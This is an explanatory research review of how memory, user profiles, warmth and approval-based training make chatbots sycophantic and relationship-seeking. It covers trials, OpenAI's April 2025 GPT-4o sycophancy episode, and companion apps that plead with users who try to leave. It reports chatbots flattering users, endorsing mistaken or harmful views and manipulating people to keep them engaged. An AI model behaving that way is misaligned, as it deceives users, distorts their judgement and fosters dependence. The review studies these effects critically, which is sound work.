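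Wang and colleagues tested profiles and retrieved memories separately in 13 models, scoring each model's resistance to sycophancy out of 100. Profiles caused most of the decline in scores. GPT-5.4 fell from 76 to 10 with a profile but only to 73 with memories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 49 to 1 with a profile and rose slightly, to 52, with memories. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite also barely changed with memories alone, but Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from nearly 100 to 41.

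The falls look dramatic partly because of how Wang and colleagues scored the answers. A language model judged how far each answer had moved from a general one towards the preferences stated in the user's profile. When the researchers reversed a preference in the profile, 95 per cent of the answers switched sides. Models therefore follow a profile closely, but some of what the researchers counted as sycophancy could be tailoring that the user had asked for. Memories may have had little effect because the software sometimes skipped retrieving them, and because the stored conversations contained nothing that answered the question.

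### Memories that keep the mistake and lose the correction

Memory has a much larger effect when the notes record a user's mistaken opinion on the topic being asked about. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user stated a false belief about science or medicine, or a dubious moral view, and an assistant politely corrected it. Five models then answered a related question, given either the full conversation or notes made from it by one of three commercial memory systems. The researchers counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the user's wrong answer.

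On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 6 per cent of the time with the full conversation and 17 to 41 per cent with notes, depending on the memory system. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 2 to 40 per cent with the Mem0 system, and Kimi K2.5's from 16 to 70 per cent. The increases were far smaller on scientific and medical questions. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.5 per cent to at most about 4 per cent, and MiniMax 2.5's did not increase with MemOS, one of the three systems.

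Much of this happens because Mem0's notes leave out the assistant's side of the conversation. Mem0 supplied an average of 1.3 notes, or about 47 tokens (words or pieces of words), for each moral conversation. With those notes, GPT-5.2 switched about as often when the assistant had firmly challenged the user (42 per cent) as when it had agreed (44 per cent). The rate fell to 7 per cent if the user had admitted being wrong. When the researchers replaced Mem0's notes with summaries of about the same length that kept both sides of the conversation, the switching rate fell from 41 to 13 per cent. In the example of the two brothers, a note recording the chatbot's objection might have prevented the problem.

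The models may also have treated a note about the user's values as a hint about the sort of answer the user wanted. When Bensal and colleagues added a warning that notes might contain opinions or misconceptions, the rate on moral questions dropped from 41 to 27 per cent. Notes also helped when the user had been right, leading models to correct their own wrong answers to moral questions in most cases.

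The overall score on Hu and colleagues' benchmark, OP-Bench, can be harder to interpret because it combines three faults: sycophancy, bringing up personal details for no reason, and repetition. The researchers tested six models with and without memory on 1,700 items, and overall scores fell by between 26 and 61 per cent when they added memory. Only 400 of the items concern sycophancy. On items in which the user stated something false, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted less with every memory system tested. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 81 out of 100 to between 38 and 44, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 89 to between 56 and 62.

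Together, the five studies make it likely that profiles and memory increase sycophancy in many models. The size of the effect depends on the model, what the notes leave out and the instructions that come with them. Newer models are not reliably less sycophantic. GPT 5.1 resisted the students' profiles in Jain and colleagues' test, but the later GPT-5.4 gave way almost completely in Wang and colleagues' test.

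### Does personalisation cause dependence?

The evidence that personalisation causes dependence is weak, though the claim is plausible. None of these studies measured dependence, and the one large trial that isolated personalisation found no effect on closeness. Kirk and colleagues' trial of relationship-seeking chatbots found that memory did not make the chatbots more appealing, but it made people more inclined to see them as friends than as tools. Personalisation now looks unlikely to have a strong effect on most people within a few days, but it could still have a slow effect over months or a strong effect on a minority.

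The evidence that memory makes a chatbot more agreeable is stronger than the evidence that memory creates attachment in this way. If memory made a chatbot more agreeable, and agreement quickly made people feel closer to it, the memory group in the DeepMind trial should have felt closer to their chatbots than the control group did, but they did not. However, Akbulut and colleagues did not measure how sycophantic their chatbots were, and a set exercise on what makes a healthy relationship gives a chatbot fewer chances to take the user's side than a real quarrel does. Separate trials have examined whether agreement brings people back.

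Personalisation could appear to create attachment even if it had no effect. In the trial, closeness rose with use in every group, including the one whose chatbot started afresh each day. Outside a trial, chatbots also build up the longest memories of the people who use them most. A survey would therefore find that people with highly personalised chatbots feel closer to them.

Memory may matter more for keeping a bond going than for starting one. Members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI take trouble to keep a partner's character consistent, which suggests that continuity matters a good deal to them. A trial that gives people a new chatbot for a week cannot test whether memory helps sustain an existing bond. Researchers would have to recruit people who are already attached and switch memory off for some of them, which would be hard to justify ethically.

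## Does a chatbot that seeks a relationship make people want more of it?

A chatbot that seeks a relationship probably does make people want more of it, but only modestly. After four weeks of daily conversations, British adults who had talked to a warm, relationship-seeking chatbot were sadder to stop than those who had talked to a cold one, and more inclined to look for AI companionship in future. Yet by then they found their chatbot only slightly more engaging than the other group found theirs. Kirk and colleagues, who ran the trial, take this combination as an early signal of dependence. The trial is the best evidence on the question so far, but it relied mostly on people's own reports of their feelings, and participants could not freely choose how much to use the chatbot.

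### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure a person takes in an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, as when someone returns to a restaurant because they enjoyed the food. But liking and wanting depend on partly different brain processes.

Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, recount the experiments that led them to this view. Researchers destroyed almost all the dopamine in certain reward pathways of rats' brains. The rats never again ate or drank voluntarily, but when someone put a sweet solution in their mouths, they licked their lips as other rats do. They still liked sugar but no longer wanted it. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats pursued food more eagerly but showed no more enjoyment of it.

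According to the theory that followed in 1993, repeated drug use makes the wanting system over-reactive in susceptible people, especially when something reminds them of the drug, but does not increase their enjoyment to match. In one ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

A widening gap between wanting and liking is a warning sign because people normally stop doing something when they enjoy it less. Suppose a man talks to a chatbot every evening and the conversations become repetitive. If his wanting doesn't fall with his liking, he keeps opening the app for conversations he no longer much enjoys. This is one way emotional dependence could begin, though it is not dependence by itself.

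### How a steering vector works

To test whether seeking a relationship makes people want more of a chatbot, researchers need versions that differ in how much they do this and as little as possible in other ways. A relationship-seeking chatbot invites a bond, for example by claiming to have feelings, telling stories about its own "life" or appearing invested in the user. Developers can ask for this behaviour in written instructions, but a participant can undo them by telling the chatbot to talk differently. Kirk and colleagues therefore changed the model's internal calculations.

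As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which software adds to the activations while the model runs. If *h* is the original list and *v* is the vector, the next layer receives

*h* + λ*v*

where λ sets the strength and direction of the change. Take lists of only three numbers, with *h* = (2, −1, 0.5) and *v* = (0.4, 0.2, −0.6). At λ = 0.5 the next layer receives (2.2, −0.9, 0.2), and at λ = −1 it receives (1.6, −1.2, 1.1). At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual.

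To find a suitable *v*, the researchers had language models write thousands of test cases, each with one reply that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. Training adjusted *v* and left the model itself alone. For each pair of replies, the software set *d* to +1 or −1 at random, added *dv* to the activations, and tried to raise this score:

log σ(*d*β[log *R*(seeking) − log *R*(avoiding)])

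*R* is the probability of a reply with the vector added, divided by its probability without the vector. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the vector may pull the model from its normal behaviour. When *d* is +1, the score rises if the vector favours the seeking reply, and when *d* is −1, it rises if the vector favours the avoiding one. A single vector can therefore make the chatbot warmer or colder.

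The researchers applied the vector to a middle layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. They simulated users who asked the chatbot, partway through a conversation, to behave more like a close friend or more like a tool. Chatbots that relied on written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered ones shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a calibration study, 297 people found the chatbot steadily more relationship-seeking as λ increased, with hardly any loss of coherence.

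The vector also made the model more sycophantic. In automated tests, its sycophancy score rose from 36.9 per cent at λ = −1.5 to 88.6 per cent at λ = 1.5. The trials used a narrower range of λ, but people who had a warm chatbot probably had a more sycophantic one too. The results cannot show how much of the effect came from warmth alone.

### The two trials

The main trial, in spring 2025, enrolled 2,028 UK adults, of whom 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 finished the trial. The researchers randomly gave each person one of five chatbots, with λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and about 400 people used each. They assigned half the participants to talk about their emotional and personal lives and half to debate British policy, and gave half of them a chatbot with memory. Participants chose from 25 topics and talked for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. On Fridays they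 also answered questions about their attachment to the chatbot.

A second trial gave 1,506 other people a single session and questioned them again about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other, so comparing a month of use with a single session gives weaker evidence than comparing groups within either trial.

The main results compare the two warm chatbots (λ above 0) with the two cold ones (λ below 0) and leave out the unsteered one. Few people use a deliberately cold and formal chatbot, so the difference between a warm chatbot and the one they would otherwise use is probably smaller than the difference the trial measured.

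### What people liked

In the first conversation, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the next 19 sessions after the first, ratings of the warm chatbots fell by about 3.2 points (0.17 a session), and ratings of the cold ones rose by about 3.6 (0.19 a session). Slightly more than half of the change therefore came from people getting used to the cold chatbots, and enjoyment of the warm ones fell only a little.

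Developers who train a model on ratings of single conversations would overestimate how appealing warmth is after a month by a factor of nearly three. People never found the warm chatbots clearly more helpful.

The table gives the average effects of warmth and of subject matter, in points out of 100.

| Outcome | Warm compared with cold | Emotional topics compared with political |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | no clear difference |
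| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | no clear difference | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Finding that AI seems conscious | +11.0 | +5.4 |

Warmth most affected what people took the chatbot to be. Subject matter affected how far they relied on it more than warmth did, and the difference in reliance between the two kinds of topic grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Some of that difference comes from the questions, which covered whether people wished to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and whether they had acted on its advice. Someone who has spent the week debating tax policy has received less advice to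 act on. Even so, the result suggests that a company could make its assistant much less warm and still have users who rely on it, if they bring it their personal problems.

Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked near λ = 0.5 and were lower when the chatbot's warmth was at full strength. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. A chatbot that displays too much emotion, or claims experiences it cannot have had, may put people off in a similar way. The trial tested only five strengths, so the exact peak is uncertain. The level of warmth that people enjoyed most was also roughly the level at which they grew most attached, so a company that adjusted its chatbot purely to suit users' tastes would tend to increase attachment even if it didn't intend to.

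### Sadness, goodbyes and future use

The trial measured attachment mainly by asking users each week to rate the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Users of the warm chatbots scored 6.04 points higher on average. Sadness also grew over the month in every group, by 1.92 points a week overall, and grew faster the warmer the chatbot was. The trial's estimates imply a rise of about 2.4 points a week with the warm chatbots and 1.5 with the cold ones, so most of the growth would have happened without any warmth.

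The rise came mainly in the last week, which makes it harder to interpret. In the first three weeks, participants who finished for the week knew that the conversations would resume on Monday, but in the fourth week the conversations were about to end for good. The same question therefore meant something different, and people may have answered as they would at the end of any pleasant month-long activity. That does not explain why the warm chatbots produced more sadness on average, but it weakens the case that attachment was building steadily.

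At the very end, the researchers also told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and finishing immediately. Pay was fixed, so people who said goodbye spent extra time without earning more. Forty-four per cent did so. Their sadness ratings averaged 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who left, so the ratings were linked to people's willingness to give up a little time for a goodbye.

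After a single session, the odds of a goodbye were about half as high, with roughly 28 per cent of people saying goodbye to a chatbot they had only just met, presumably out of politeness or curiosity. Goodbyes were most common with the moderately warm chatbots, but the coldest one also received many, and the warm and cold groups did not differ reliably overall. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot, 15.8 per cent felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 per cent for the others.

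The most direct evidence on whether people want more is a 5.8-point increase in their stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future. The analysis accounted for their answers before the trial, and a single session had no clear effect a month later. But people often don't do what they say they will, and nobody followed these participants afterwards to see whether they sought a companion.

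### Did wanting separate from liking?

Kirk and colleagues interpret these results as showing that people came to like the warm chatbots less but want them more. Enjoyment declined, while sadness at parting and interest in AI companionship increased. They acknowledge that early excitement also fades in good human relationships as attachment deepens. But they argue that people in a deepening friendship should also feel increasingly understood, whereas in the trial that feeling fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with warmer chatbots.

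The researchers also looked for the pattern in individuals, by checking whether each person's liking and sadness went up or down over the month:

| | Sadness rose | Sadness fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The paper describes the 23 per cent whose liking fell while their sadness rose as showing signals of "dependency formation". That is a strong label for a classification that uses only the direction of each trend, so that someone whose liking fell by one point and whose sadness rose by one point would count. Sadness rose for about 68 per cent of people and liking fell for about 41 per cent, so if the two trends were unrelated, about 28 per cent would show both. The actual figure is lower, which means that liking and wanting, measured in this way, still tended to move together.

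Warmth made the combination more common, raising it from about 21 per cent of people to about 25. That is one extra person for every 23 who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. There was one extra person for every 11 who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot rather than politics with a cold one. The researchers call these figures the "number needed to harm", a term from medicine, although the trial did not show that anybody with this pattern came to harm.

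Sadness at parting is also a doubtful measure of wanting, since someone can be sad that a holiday is over without feeling any urge to book another. In Robinson and Berridge's theory, wanting is an urge that reminders set off, and people can have it without knowing. They describe cocaine users who could press one button for a very weak dose or another for salt water. The users said that both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the one for cocaine more often. Distress when something ends belongs to a rival account of addiction, in which people keep taking a drug mainly to escape the misery of being without it.

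Studies of social media suggest a more direct way to measure wanting. *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward* (Wadsley and Ihssen, 2022) asked 411 young adults to press keys that made images of app logos seem to move closer or further away. People were quicker to approach social-media logos than other logos, and those who showed this tendency most strongly checked their accounts most often. But the tendency did not predict problematic use, whereas people's own reports of their urges did. A reaction-time test is therefore not automatically better than asking people about their urges, and Kirk and colleagues' reliance on questionnaires is less of a weakness than it first appears.

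The same study offered people either money or twice the usual number of likes on their next post, and raised the sum until they took the money. A chatbot trial could offer a similar choice between money and extra conversations. Attendance in the Kirk trial can't show how much people wanted the conversations because participants were paid to turn up, as they were in the DeepMind trial.

The Kirk trial also didn't compare chatbots with another pastime. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial that did, assigning 183 people either to chat with an AI companion every day or to play word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. Daily practice can evidently create a habit without any emotional bond.

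The published summary of Gausen's talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, calls the patterns in this research "addiction-like". Kirk and colleagues are more careful. They note that a larger dose normally makes an addiction worse, whereas their warmest chatbot produced less attachment than a moderately warm one. They add that severe addiction means carrying on despite harm, which they did not observe. They think displacement may be a better description, where time with the chatbot replaces time that could have been spent on something more rewarding.

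### Effects on mental health

Displacement matters only if people get less from the chatbot than they would from the alternatives, and over a month they seem to have got little from it. The researchers combined standard questionnaires into two scores, one for emotional health (depression, anxiety and wellbeing) and one for social health (loneliness and social contact). Warmth had no detectable effect on either. For emotional health, the trial's margin of error rules out an average difference of more than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction, which is much smaller than what is usually considered a small effect.

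People felt 2.5 points better straight after talking to a warm chatbot than after talking to a cold one, but this benefit also faded over the month. Those who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy (0.06 standard deviations). When Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had only one session, the policy group had improved and the personal group had stayed about the same. That comparison is not randomised, but it suggests that people who talked about their troubles with this chatbot missed out on a benefit more than they were harmed. These results are averages for the general public, and the model had no special training in therapy, so they do not rule out benefit or harm for people in distress.

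### Are chatbots becoming more relationship-seeking?

Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same 100 prompts and had GPT-4.1 score each reply for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year. The median model released in 2025 matched their own chatbot at a steering strength of λ = 0.28, more than halfway from the unsteered model to the strength that produced the most attachment.

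The researchers took only one reply to each prompt, and a chatbot's manner can change a lot over a long conversation. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) tested longer exchanges with eight models that were free to consumers in April 2026. Another language model played four invented users, such as a recently widowed retiree who starts by looking for something to do. Over as many as 12 turns, these users began to treat the chatbot as a person, express affection for it and let it make decisions for them, and they persisted even when it resisted. In control conversations, the same users did none of this.

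Six of the eight models encouraged the bond significantly more when the user escalated in all three ways at once. Models from the same company behaved much more alike than models from different companies, which suggests that companies' training choices matter more than model size. The two language models that scored the conversations agreed on the ranking of the eight models but reached opposite conclusions on 10 of 24 planned comparisons, so how much each model encouraged the bond is uncertain.

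Relationship-seeking appears to have grown across the industry while sycophancy stayed roughly level, even though the steering vector increased both traits together in a single model. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models released up to September 2026 and found all of them sycophantic, with no significant trend since 2024. However, the two studies used different prompts and scoring methods, and the relationship-seeking data stop in 2025.

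### How companionship develops

The Kirk trial shows that warmth can increase attachment but reveals little about how that attachment forms. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 Americans who used Replika or Character.AI. They proposed that a user's picture of the chatbot leads to a sense of social contact with it, then to more involvement and self-disclosure, and finally to attachment or dependence.

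When the researchers considered all their measures together, the best predictor of parasocial interaction was perceived agency, the belief that the chatbot can think, plan and act. Parasocial interaction is the feeling of being with a friend that people also get from television presenters who don't know them. It was the best predictor of engagement, which in turn best predicted attachment and signs of dependence. How human the chatbot seemed mattered less once the researchers accounted for perceived agency. If that is right, people could become attached to a capable and responsive assistant even if it doesn't claim to have feelings.

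The order of the steps is much less certain than the connections between them. Hwang and colleagues tested 840 possible paths through their measures, and all were statistically significant except those involving how positive people's disclosures were. When nearly all the measures are related, such a test does little to distinguish between theories. About half the paths also remained significant when the researchers swapped the two middle steps. People already attached to a chatbot may come to credit it with more agency, and a survey taken at one time cannot rule that out.

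In a second study, 110 of these users talked once a week for four weeks to "Study Bot", a plain chatbot built on GPT-4.1. Short instructions told it to act as an AI companion, listen and respond, and keep its answers brief. After each session, participants rated it on the same questions they had answered about their own companion. By the third week, their ratings of the two had begun to converge, and the researchers concluded that people can develop this kind of companionship in as few as four conversations.

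When people rated their attachment to Study Bot, they probably carried over their feelings, or their habits of answering, from their own companions. On a seven-point scale, Study Bot scored 0.30 points below those companions after the first session, 0.79 below after the second and 0.24 below after the fourth, so attachment was almost as high after one session as after four. People are unlikely to have formed a bond with Study Bot in one session nearly as strong as the one they had with a companion they had used for over a month. Hwang and colleagues also found that people's ratings of their own companions strongly predicted their ratings of Study Bot.

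Survivorship bias may explain part of the later recovery, since only 84 people completed the fourth session and less engaged people were more likely to drop out. Ratings of how troubled people would be without the chatbot were about 0.65 points lower for Study Bot than for their own companions throughout, so people could report feeling attached to a new chatbot and still expect to miss it less.

### Closeness with chatbots and with people

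Kleinert (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that AI created more closeness than human partners did in emotional exchanges, but only when the researchers labelled it as human. The words alone were evidently enough to bring people closer. Users of ChatGPT or Replika know they are talking to a machine, so their attachment has to form despite that knowledge, as it did to some extent in the Kirk trial.

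People in a relationship with a chatbot seem about as satisfied as people with human partners. *The Imitation of Intimacy* (Masterson, Ye and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 150 people whose partner was a chatbot, a person they saw face to face, or a person at a distance, and found comparable satisfaction across the three groups. More intimate relationships were also more satisfying. But someone who tires of an AI partner can stop opening the app, while someone unhappy in a marriage may stay for years because of children, money or a shared home. A survey of current relationships therefore includes many unhappy human couples and few people who tried an AI partner and disliked it, so similar scores do not mean that the two kinds of relationship are equally likely to satisfy someone who enters one.

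## Why do chatbots agree with people, and does that bring them back?

Developers train chatbots partly on answers that people have approved of, and people often approve of answers that agree with them. After talking to an agreeable chatbot, people say they are more likely to use it again. It is less clear whether they do, because the main trials either lasted a single session or paid people to return. Some companion apps also try more directly to keep users from leaving, by answering a goodbye with a plea or a hint of something left unsaid. In experiments this delays people's departure, though usually by less than a minute and a half.

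### How training on approval produces agreement

The people who judge a chatbot's answers in post-training often do so in pairs, choosing the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts those choices. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how this process can turn a mild preference for agreement into a strong habit. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The most common version assumes that

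P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B))

where *r* is an answer's score and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent.

Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Answer A agrees and answer B corrects the mistake. If raters choose A 60 per cent of the time, A's score has to exceed B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

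Developers next train the chatbot to maximise its average score minus β times the distance between its answer probabilities and those of the model they started with. A smaller β allows a bigger change. (Shapira and colleagues use the same letter for the inverse of this number.) The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(*r*/β), where *r* is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

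The strength of the training, set by β, determines how far the model shifts towards the answer the raters prefer. With β at 0.1, the odds of A against B grow by a factor of e^(0.405/0.1), or about 57. If the original model was equally likely to give either answer, the trained one agrees with the user about 98 per cent of the time. With β at 1, it would agree 60 per cent of the time, the same rate at which the raters preferred agreement.

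The result also depends on how often the model originally agreed with this mistake. A model that started at 1 per cent would end up at about 37 per cent, and one that never agreed would not change. Sycophancy should therefore grow most on questions where the model was already unsure.

This example leaves out the fact that real training never reaches the ideal solution, and that the reward model's scores contain errors because it learns from a limited number of comparisons. It also leaves out the many ways to agree with somebody. For example, there might be ten agreeing answers and one correction. Raters might prefer nine of the agreeing answers to the correction 60 per cent of the time but almost always reject the tenth, which is grovelling. The agreeing answers would then have a slightly lower average score than the correction, so very light training would make the model agree a little less.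 Training with β at 0.1 would nearly eliminate the grovelling answer and make the other nine far more likely, so the model would agree much more.

Raters also often prefer the truth. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that did not, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When the researchers generated several answers to a question and kept the highest-scoring one, increasing the number of candidates made the chosen answers more sycophantic on these questions and less sycophantic on the others. Training on approval therefore pushes a chatbot towards agreement on a sizeable minority of questions.

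Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that if the second reason is important, the bias should be worst when the person who asked the question also judges the answer. A ChatGPT user who clicks the thumbs-up button is doing roughly that.

### The April 2025 update to ChatGPT

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. The updated model flattered people, but it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Staff changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night to limit the damage. On Monday they started restoring the previous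 version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. (OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o itself, in August, was a separate decision.)

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the shift worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish a test that removed one change at a time, so how much the ratings contributed is uncertain.

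OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem:

- Its standard evaluations of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy in particular.

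Testers were uneasy about the update, but OpenAI released it because users liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". When a company tests a chatbot by asking people whether they like it, a sycophantic one will tend to pass, for the same reason that training on people's ratings tends to produce one. In its first statement on the episode, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

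The company also admitted that it had not focused on people who use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it said was less common a year earlier. Agreement is especially hard to detect in such advice, because testers can seldom look up the right answer to a question about a quarrel.

### Agreement and quarrels

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on nearly 12,000 requests for advice, accounts of conflicts and descriptions of harmful behaviour. It reports that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, which appears to mean 49 percentage points, averaged over three sets of material. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time, and the models' rate was about 48 points higher. The models also sided with the writer in 51 per cent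 of Reddit posts where readers had ruled against them, and endorsed 47 per cent of the harmful actions.

The Decoder describes someone who asked whether it was all right to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply said that visitors to such a park are meant to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable". The researchers chose only Reddit posts where the community had blamed the writer, so the human rate of agreement was zero by design, and the 51 per cent figure overstates the gap on ordinary quarrels. However, models released up to September 2026 were no less sycophantic, as an earlier section reported.

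Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict and read one reply that either supported them or said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were roughly one and a half to three times as large for the imagined conflicts. In letters to the other person, 75 per cent of participants who had received the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received the supportive one.

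Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and thought its answers were better. They said they were more likely to go back to it with similar questions, by 0.61 points out of seven in the live conversations, a rise of 13 per cent from about 4.7 to 5.3.

One of the imagined-conflict experiments also varied the chatbot's tone. A warm, humanlike style made no difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. This result helps separate the effects of warmth and sycophancy, which the steering vector in the Kirk trial increased together. At least for judgements about a quarrel, agreement seems to matter more than tone, so making a chatbot sound more like a machine would probably not reduce the effect of its agreement. In the other imagined-conflict experiment, people who thought a human had written the reply trusted it more than those who thought an AI had,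 but agreement swayed both groups equally.

The main weakness of these experiments is that the comparison chatbot disapproved of what the user had done, so the results combine the effect of support with the effect of criticism. Someone who has just been criticised may be more willing to apologise and less keen to come back. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot because they found that people often took neutral answers as approval. In the live conversations, the researchers also could not tell who had been at fault, and some participants may have been right not to apologise.

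### Three weeks of agreement

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a neutral chatbot that set out several points of view without taking sides. Their five studies involved 3,075 Americans, and all the chatbots ran on the same version of GPT-4o with different instructions.

The first two studies compared what people want from a chatbot with what a sycophantic one gives them. People who described a personal problem said they wanted much more care and reassurance from someone close to them than from AI, but about the same amount of practical advice. Yet after talking to the sycophantic chatbot, people rated it higher than the neutral one on care (d = 0.54) and reassurance (d = 0.73), but not on advice. In the third study, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot made people expect that a friend,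 partner or relative would take slightly more effort to understand them (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had talked the problem through enough (d = 0.26).

The fourth study lasted three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations in which they were considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The chatbots kept no memory from one conversation to the next.

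People normally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family rather than a chatbot. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one (d = 0.19), leaving people nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot. The difference appeared early and lasted for the three weeks, which suggests a quick shift more than a gradual one. But people felt more understood by the chatbot over time, and this feeling grew faster in the sycophantic group.

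The sycophantic group was less satisfied with its contact with other people, at 5.51 out of seven compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20), although it spent no less time with them. Ibrahim and colleagues think this is because participants were comparing other people with the chatbot. The neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the chatbot, compared with only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. Their statistical analysis fits this explanation, but they did not vary how understood participants felt independently of the chatbot's other qualities.

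These effects are small, and the researchers had labelled the satisfaction measure exploratory in advance. They tracked satisfaction during the study, but surveyed the people without a chatbot only at the start and end, so the satisfaction result has no comparison with people who weren't using one. The sycophantic chatbot may have made human company less satisfying, or the neutral one may have made it slightly more satisfying.

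In a further experiment with 1,099 people, the sycophantic chatbot did not make users blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's point of view less, than the neutral one did. These results do not directly contradict those of Cheng and colleagues, who asked different questions. But they suggest that some of the large effects in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from the critical chatbot making people more willing to admit fault.

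### Do people come back?

In Ibrahim and colleagues' fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three kinds of chatbot, which were unlabelled, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot received 54.6 per cent of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity.

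This is good evidence that many people like agreement when they first encounter it, though nearly half chose something else. Each conversation had only three turns, and wanting to continue a conversation doesn't mean someone will return next week. The three-week study comes closer to testing whether people return. About 84 per cent of the people with a chatbot completed all 12 conversations, and the drop-out rate did not differ reliably between the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions. If agreement strongly drew people back, fewer would probably have left the sycophantic chatbot. However, participants were paid to attend, as in the DeepMind and Kirk trials, which would hide all but a powerful effect.

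A better test would give people free access to one chatbot or another and count how often they opened it. Companies can do this easily. In its account of the April update, OpenAI says its user trials track "usage patterns", but does not report whether people used the sycophantic version more.

### What companion apps say when users try to leave

Companion apps sometimes try to prolong a conversation when a user is ending it. Many users say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app, which signals that they are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in between 11 and 23 per cent of conversations in three collections. Among some of the longest conversations, the share was more than half.

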